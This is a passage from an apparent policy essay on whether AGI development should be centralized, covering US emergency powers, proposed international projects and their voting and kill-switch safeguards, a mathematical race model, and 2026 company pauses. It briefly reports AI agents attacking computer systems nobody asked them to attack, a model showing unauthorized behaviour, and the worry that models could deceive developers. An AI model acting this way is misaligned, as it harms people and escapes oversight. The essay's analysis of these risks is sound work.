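These legal doubts give companies only limited protection. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if a credible threat was enough to change the company's behavior.

Allocation is the power that could centralize development. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips. Suppose the president found these chips scarce and essential to defense, told manufacturers to supply a national project first, and assigned it capacity in the large commercial data centers. Other labs could still legally train a rival model, but they would not have the chips to do it, so the effect on frontier competitors would be close to a ban. They could keep selling existing models and improving small ones.

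During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers in this way, but presidents have barely used the power since. The government already restricts the supply of chips to foreign competitors, and it tightened those limits again in November 2026, as Dille reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). Rationing chips among American labs would be a much bigger step. Courts have recently been skeptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws, although this law plainly authorizes the president to direct some economic activity.

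Congress can also narrow the act or let it lapse. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would limit presidents less than it seems to, because they declare national emergencies themselves. In September Phillips reported that the act was due to expire in December. It has lapsed before, most recently for several weeks in autumn 2025.

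### Ownership

The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI lab against its owners' wishes would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require fair payment. Payment for Anthropic alone would have been nearly a trillion dollars at its May valuation.

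Government ownership is the only measure that fully addresses Spencer Ackerman's complaint about the men who run the AI companies, because every weaker measure leaves them in charge. But Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a private company. If the lab had been nationalized, Pete Hegseth or another official could have replaced the managers who refused.

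The policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of any size, and the history of the Defense Production Act lends him some support. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that a law made for wartime mobilization has become a general tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. Powers over AI could spread in the same way, and a government that owned one lab would be tempted to favor it over the others. This is a good argument against public ownership of an ordinary industry, but it is less decisive if one private company is about to gain an advantage that no government could later take away.

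### Is centralization inevitable?

Some supporters of a centralized project argue that one is coming anyway, so it is best to start early and design it well. In Forethought's research note, Hadshar and Davidson agree that early design would be wise if centralization were certain, but they reject three arguments that it is certain.

The first argument is that training runs may become so expensive that only one project can afford them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and its services earn $250 billion. Two projects that split the market would each take in $125 billion and cover their costs. With three projects, each would take in about $83 billion and lose money. In general, a market can support two projects if total revenue is more than twice the cost of one. Competition would probably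 lower prices and therefore total revenue, so the real threshold is higher. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated cost, and that antitrust law works against monopolies. The antitrust point is weak here, since a government that wanted a merger could permit one.

The second argument is that one lab will automate its own research, pull away from the others and gain a decisive advantage. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think that rules could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. A government could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Hadshar and Davidson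 believe that such measures, implemented well, could make the risk very low. But a government would have to impose them before the leader became strong enough to refuse, and nobody knows how large an advantage a tenfold difference in effective computing would be by then.

The third argument, from Aschenbrenner, is that officials will take over once they see what AGI means for national security. Hadshar and Davidson also expect heavy government involvement, but note that it could come through defense contracts and public-private partnerships instead. Events in 2026 support this point. Officials became alarmed about a model's hacking abilities and within three months had a say in when the leading labs released new systems, but the labs remained separate competitors. Officials might respond differently to a model that could decide a war, and the date in Aschenbrenner's forecast has not yet come.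 For now, there is good evidence that governments will want control of AGI, but much less evidence that they will want only one project.

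## What would an international AGI project look like?

Proposals for an international AGI project range from a shared research laboratory to a treaty organization with the sole right to build AGI. Three designs cover most of this range. A "CERN for AI" would pool public money and researchers, as CERN does for physics. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would put all advanced AI development in one secure facility and ban it everywhere else. "Intelsat for AGI" would resemble a company with the United States as majority shareholder. It is modeled on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

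| | CERN for AI (European blueprint) | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated countries, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any country, ideally led by the US and China | Nine founders led by the US; others can buy in |
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and work at the frontier "one day" | Safe AGI, built slowly | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Monopoly | None | Worldwide, above a computing threshold | Among members, with pressure on others to stop |
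| Ownership | A public European body | Member states, with details left open | Countries, companies and individuals |
| Voting | A board of member states | Not specified | By equity, with two-thirds for major decisions |

### CERN for AI

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. Under the convention, CERN does no military work and publishes its results. It has never had a monopoly, and the United States kept running its own particle accelerators.

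An AGI project could hardly copy all of this. If it published everything, anyone with enough chips could build the same system. The United States would also be unlikely to accept one vote among many while its companies lead the field.

Many proposals that borrow CERN's name do not aim at AGI. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would propose a European AI Research Council to pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’*, 2024). Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticizes earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. The Commission's own scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, also grew out of a concern with science. A Science|Business commentary, *The European Commission is playing with words*, calls for a real pan-European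 research center instead.

The most ambitious of these European plans is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint that the Brussels think tank published in early 2025. It describes an institution that would make Europe more competitive from the start and could one day work on the most advanced AI systems. Some researchers would work in permanent teams, while others would join programs run by directors with wide freedom, as at ARPA, the American agency that built the internet's precursor. A board of member states would have final control, and two expert boards would check that the work served the mission and advise on scaling up and releasing systems.

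The Centre for Future Generations puts the project's cost at €30–35 billion over three years. That is a lot for a research institute, but Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. In response to this gap, the think tank points to DeepSeek, which did well with relatively few resources. DeepSeek's success suggests that a lab with less money can get close to the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that such a lab can lead.

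This plan would not create a centralized project, because private labs would keep operating. It might even add a competitor to the race, though one more focused on reliability than most. The CERN-like project that Barnett and Scher mention would have no rivals, because it would follow a worldwide halt.

### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worry that testing a finished model may be too late. If a system can become dangerous during training, somebody has to watch the training and be able to stop it. They conclude that all advanced development should happen in one place, under constant oversight, and that governments should ban it elsewhere.

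Cloud-computing companies would do much of the enforcement, because they already track large jobs on their machines. Member governments would forbid them to host any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Later, members would track advanced AI chips and deny both the chips and the equipment to make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

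The facility would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to make versions that were provably safe. It would build stronger systems only after that succeeded, and if it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, each scientist would know only part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral site and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Any country could join and share in the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, but few people would have access to the core research.

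The ban would become harder to enforce over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation for the same result, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and end up policing many more computers. The facility could accidentally make this worse if it found ways to get the same ability out of smaller models and those methods leaked, because others could apply them to large models and leap ahead.

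If every major power joined, MAGIC would do more to end racing than either of the other designs. Its effect on concentrated power is impossible to predict, because Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the same consortium together with a global cap on computing power, promises "democratic oversight" but gives no procedure for it, though the only organization in the world with AGI would badly need one.

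Hausenloy and colleagues also leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries could impose national bans and later turn them into a treaty. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and no government expected the chemicals to give it a decisive military advantage.

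### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the most detailed of the three designs in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of skill. He tentatively favors an international project, though he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note.

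The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the "Five Eyes" alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as important, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He leaves China out because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as a founder.

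Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold, would need the project's approval, as well as checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he hopes it would put the project far enough ahead to slow down or pause at the most dangerous points.

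Countries that did not join but stopped frontier training would be "in good standing". They could buy limited access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with members.

MacAskill divides the equity like this:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
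- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

### Who could outvote whom?

Votes are allocated by equity, but only countries can vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make all of them alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model and which goals and values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

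The effect of the two-thirds rule depends on which shares carry votes, and MacAskill does not fully settle this. In the forum copy of his note, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he explains in a footnote that the United States gets a majority because it would probably not agree to less. He does not specify in any of the twelve footnotes whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

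| Shares that vote | US share of votes | Nine founders' share | Does the US alone have two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

If all equity is voted, the nine founders together have 67%, barely more than the 66.7% they need. An average ally would have 15% ÷ 8, or about 1.9%, so a single dissenting ally could leave them short. The United States could then seek votes from the other shareholders, but it would always need about 14.7 percentage points from someone else.

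At the other extreme, if only the founders vote, the United States has 52 ÷ 67, or about 78%, of the votes and could pass a two-thirds vote even if all its allies opposed it. It has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever voting shares make up 78% of the equity or less, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

The project would probably begin close to the second extreme. Companies and individuals get no votes for the shares they buy. Countries in good standing probably get none either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and the board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment. If so, the United States starts with 78% of the votes and keeps at least two-thirds until other countries have bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points for sale. The shares would be sold in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the project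 could choose a lab and make its first decisions about the AI's values before most of the shares are sold.

The requirement that six founders agree would therefore be the real check on American power. The United States would need the support of five of its eight allies, so any four of them could block it. MacAskill includes this requirement in his main proposal but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. A country with 78% of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone.

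This looks like an oversight that is easy to fix. Intelsat's founders required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% for important decisions, so American votes alone were never enough. A treaty for AGI could use the same wording.

### Could the United States break away?

MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the project's data centers once AGI existed, despite the voting rules, so he adds two physical safeguards. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders consented.

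For the division of the weights he suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. In practice the founders would probably divide the key to the encrypted weights, which is only a number. A computer chooses a random polynomial of degree five, that is, a curve with the equation

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵,

in which *k* is the key. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine all six coefficients, including *k*. Five points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through them. (The computer does the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes this exactly true.)

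The mathematics is sound, but it protects weights only in storage. Chips need decrypted weights to run or train a model, and half the chips would be in the United States. Engineers could design hardware that decrypts the weights only inside the chip and blocks their export. The allies would then have to trust that hardware even though American agencies would have physical possession of it and enough time to attack it. American researchers would also know how the project had trained its model and could try to train another.

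Kill switches have a similar weakness. An ally would have to notice the takeover and press the switch before American technicians disconnected it. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse the switches anyway. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

The larger the project's lead over outsiders, the less the allies can achieve by destroying their share of its computing power. Suppose they owned and destroyed half. If the project had ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise have assembled, the United States would still have five times as much. If the project had only three times as much, the United States would still have one and a half times as much.

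The allies' control of supplies is more solid, because producing advanced chips currently requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But an embargo would affect future chips, not the ones already running, and an intelligence explosion might take only months. The safeguards would make a takeover slower, more visible and more damaging to America's alliances, which could deter a government that was unsure about attempting one but would probably not stop a government that was determined to.

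### What happened to earlier projects

Governments considered sharing a decisive technology once before. In March 1946, a committee led by the American diplomat Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, published a plan for atomic energy. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors could police rival national programs. But if countries were banned from running such plants, finding one would be a warning in itself, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. MAGIC's ban on outside training runs follows the same reasoning.

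The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also spread the authority's plants among several countries, so if one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have theirs. MacAskill's division of data centers is similar, but a government that seizes a data center may also get a copy of the finished model.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

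Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb program, so perhaps no version of the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. But Baruch's timetable made agreement harder because it required the weaker side to stop first and trust the stronger side to keep its promises later. Intelsat for AGI would put China in much the same position.

Intelsat is the more encouraging case. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) details its history. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to develop a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat's satellites covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

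The United States began with about 60% of the votes and could not fall below 50.5%. Because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, the 12.5% rule meant that important decisions needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition.

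Those later concessions are the best evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up control on schedule. However, all sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and it did, whereas a lead in AGI might grow. MacAskill's treaty is also interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Five years could be far too long. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project would become a de facto world government, which would have little need to renegotiate.

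Intelsat also had an easier task. Countries could keep military satellites out of it, and several built separate military systems. Members of an AGI project would have to give up separate frontier training, including for military use, or the project would not have much of a monopoly. Excluding a rival was also less risky for Intelsat. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite network in 1971, but it remained small and threatened nobody, whereas a separate Chinese AGI project could be far more dangerous.

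### Speed, legitimacy and China

Intelsat took two years to negotiate, and CERN took about four from the first formal resolution to its founding. Even two years is a long time in AI, where the leading companies release stronger models every few months. Intelsat's founders saved time by keeping the group small, leaving out the United Nations, and postponing their hardest disagreements. A worldwide consortium like MAGIC could not easily do any of these things.

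MacAskill deals with bureaucracy in a similar way. He fears that a multinational project could fall behind its competitors, or manage its AI so badly that it lost control. He would therefore give the allies a say in only a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States. But whoever manages the project also decides what to tell the board and when, so the allies might not know enough about a model to recognize and block a bad release.

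Having so few founding countries also makes the project less legitimate. The nine countries have about a tenth of the world's people, and MacAskill himself calls the arrangement unjust to most of the rest. He thinks it may be the only feasible way to give any country besides the United States a real say. That is a fair defense if the alternative is an American project with no partners, but a weaker one if the alternative is well-regulated private companies in several countries, which would leave more people with some power over AI.

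China could invest in the project as an ordinary member and vote with whatever equity it bought. It would have no share of the divided weights, no access to the kill switches and no part in the six-of-nine rule. Its leaders would have to stop frontier training, relying on promises from a group that their main rival controls and that would soon be much stronger than they were. They might accept if they were far behind and badly short of chips. Otherwise the project would unite the American side, but the race would continue.

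### Where governments stood in late 2026

In autumn 2026, governments discussed international control of AI more seriously than ever before. Twenty-two leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, on September 21. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, and the prime minister of Singapore, the suggested home for MAGIC.

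Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that the world needed safeguards and should not let AI's power become concentrated in one company or country. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States and China had discussed notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, which is useful but requires far less cooperation than joint development.

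On November 9, France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Early press reports listed six governments and ten companies as signatories, but the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, including Britain, Japan, Canada, the Netherlands, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share warnings about serious incidents. The developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that a French safety group thought the declaration was too weak. The American treasury secretary took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

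At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

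Governments were therefore asking for standards, inspections and warnings. None of these statements proposes that countries build AGI together, and MacAskill distinguishes his project from an international standards agency. These efforts could still help prepare for such a project, because a ban on training outside the project needs reliable verification, and MacAskill hopes that democratic countries will form a coalition before they bargain with Washington. Six of his nine proposed founding countries signed the September call, the Paris Call or both, while New Zealand, South Korea and the United States signed neither.

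No version of an international AGI project works without the United States, so one was not feasible at the end of 2026. American leaders might object less to a project they controlled than to one with authority over them. MacAskill points out that partner countries could share the cost, supply scarce talent and guarantee a supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He says governments are far from making such threats now, and expects them to become plausible only if leaders believe an intelligence explosion is close.

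The US government would also have to reverse its domestic policy. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the agreement technology executives signed in September, after President Trump brought them together, focused mainly on self-regulation. To join Intelsat for AGI, the government would have to bar those executives' companies from training their own frontier models.

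## Would a single project reduce corner-cutting among developers?

The main safety argument for replacing several AI companies with one national or international project is that competition makes developers careless. The first company to build AGI may win most of the market, or even gain a decisive advantage. Safety work delays a company, because testing a model and fixing its faults take researchers, chips and months. If the company skips that work and loses control of its system, people everywhere bear the harm, including those at more careful companies. Each developer therefore bears the full delay from its own caution but gets only a small part of the benefit. The argument is clearest for developers in one country or alliance, where a government could merge them.

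### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Its safety level is then the probability that the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
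- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 0.3 is worth as much as cutting safety from 1 to 0.7.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

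*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40%. Halving the enmity reduces these chances to 40% and zero.

At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The follower would therefore drop every precaution to win, and the leader can stay ahead only by dropping most of its own. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of a disaster is 70%, even though both teams know the odds and consider no outcome worse. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because nobody could overtake it.

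### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Their formulas give the following results for enmity 1 and *µ* = 2, which means the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice what a team gains from dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
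| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, for example, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. More teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At enmity 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This exception is a weak argument for competition, because at that level of enmity five teams are safer than two only when the danger is already below about 5%.

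More surprisingly, information usually increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, though at low enmity it can be safer to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores for their models, so they know much more about how their capabilities compare.

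Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But a partial merger could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is 0.6 ahead in capability and the government merges the two teams behind it. If the merged team is stronger and cuts the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 rises from 40% to 70%. The published model doesn't include this effect, because it draws a team's capability in the same way however many teams there are.

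### What the model leaves out

In the model, any team can make its system completely safe if it accepts the delay. If Barnett and Scher are right that a solution to alignment may be decades away, no team can do that yet. A single project would have less reason to hurry, but it would still be dangerous unless it used the extra time to find a solution or decided not to build the system.

The model also counts only the winner's accidents, so it may understate the danger of having many projects. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real projects use similar methods, so their failures would be correlated, and the combined chance would probably be lower.

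However, the model has a single prize. Real companies compete over every release, and a company that releases late loses some sales but not the whole market. The model therefore describes a final sprint to a decisive advantage better than it describes ordinary competition.

According to a machine-written abstract of the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to settle at very low levels of safety, because they would all prefer alternatives such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. But the companies would need some way to enforce the result, and a government is the obvious body to do that.

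### Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest recent test of whether rivalry weakens safety commitments comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation.

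A leading developer withdrew a safety promise and cited competition as a reason, but a company would rather blame its rivals than its own wish to grow. The promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

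They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It gave up promises about future protections, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights, and now only recommends that security for the whole industry. The episode is therefore good evidence that rivalry leads developers to weaken their promises, but it does not show that Anthropic's models became less safe.

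The new policy is close to the model. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable system until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all competitors close to the frontier have strong safeguards, it also promises to delay where necessary to match them. It doesn't promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the leader in the model cuts safety most. The July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

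In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

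### Companies that slowed down anyway

Two leading companies slowed down without help from regulators later in the year of Anthropic's change, although the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested around the time of that change that no company could. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August, before its September halt, and moved resources to safety. The week after the September halt, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

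On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was mainly meant to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

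These delays count against the crudest version of the racing argument, in which no company ever gives up time for safety, but they are weaker evidence against the model. Under the model, a company with a larger lead can be more careful, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI's pauses fit less well, because Karpf thought it was behind Anthropic. But OpenAI had just seen its own systems misbehave, which probably made a disaster seem more likely and an embarrassing accident more damaging.

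A delay of weeks is also short compared with what may be necessary. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No company has offered to wait that long alone. Karpf thinks an unrestrained race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and objects to letting the companies set the pace at all.

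### Competition over safety

Rivals can also push each other to be more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to be less careful is also very real.

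He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account is hardly neutral, but it has some outside support. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and those frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Williams and Freund also worry that some companies will use Anthropic's February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

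In Forethought's research note, Hadshar and Davidson write that competition can also help because companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and have a reason to examine competitors' systems for faults. In his September essay, Amodei described in detail how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He added that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to publicize its failures, which would also make abuses of power harder to expose.

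Hadshar and Davidson note that companies will also build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which systems are safer. Customers can easily tell when an AI agent deletes their files, but not whether a model would deceive its developers once it was powerful enough to succeed. Competition is therefore likely to reward companies more for preventing everyday failures than for preventing AI takeover, which is the main concern under the race-focused definition.

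A company also has more influence over its rivals' safety practices when it is ahead, but Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

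### Regulating several projects, and rivalry inside one

Hadshar and Davidson argue that regulation could slow several projects without merging them. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, though Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the case. Suppose two teams have enmity 1, one leads the other by 0.3, and a regulator forbids any safety level below 0.7. The follower can no longer cut safety enough to overtake, so the leader can choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to zero. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance.

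A real regulator cannot measure a developer's safety level this directly. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. He also thinks some useful agreements between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could feasibly prevent the bad effects of racing among Western developers, but they concede that good regulation is hard in such a new field. If regulation fails, the case for a single project becomes much stronger.

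A merger might not end all racing either, because teams inside the project could still compete, perhaps for chips or for the chance to build the final system. They would probably mind losing much less than separate companies do. In the model, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety when enmity is 0.2. The project's director could also order the teams to stop, but might be in a hurry too, for instance after promising a president results before an election, or because of competition with China.

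### Would one project be faster or slower?

A single project could combine chips that companies now use separately. If three equal labs merged and put all their computing power into one training run, it would be three times as large as any of them could have managed alone. If the largest runs would otherwise have doubled in size every six months, the merger would make a run of that size possible about 9.5 months earlier (6 × log₂ 3).

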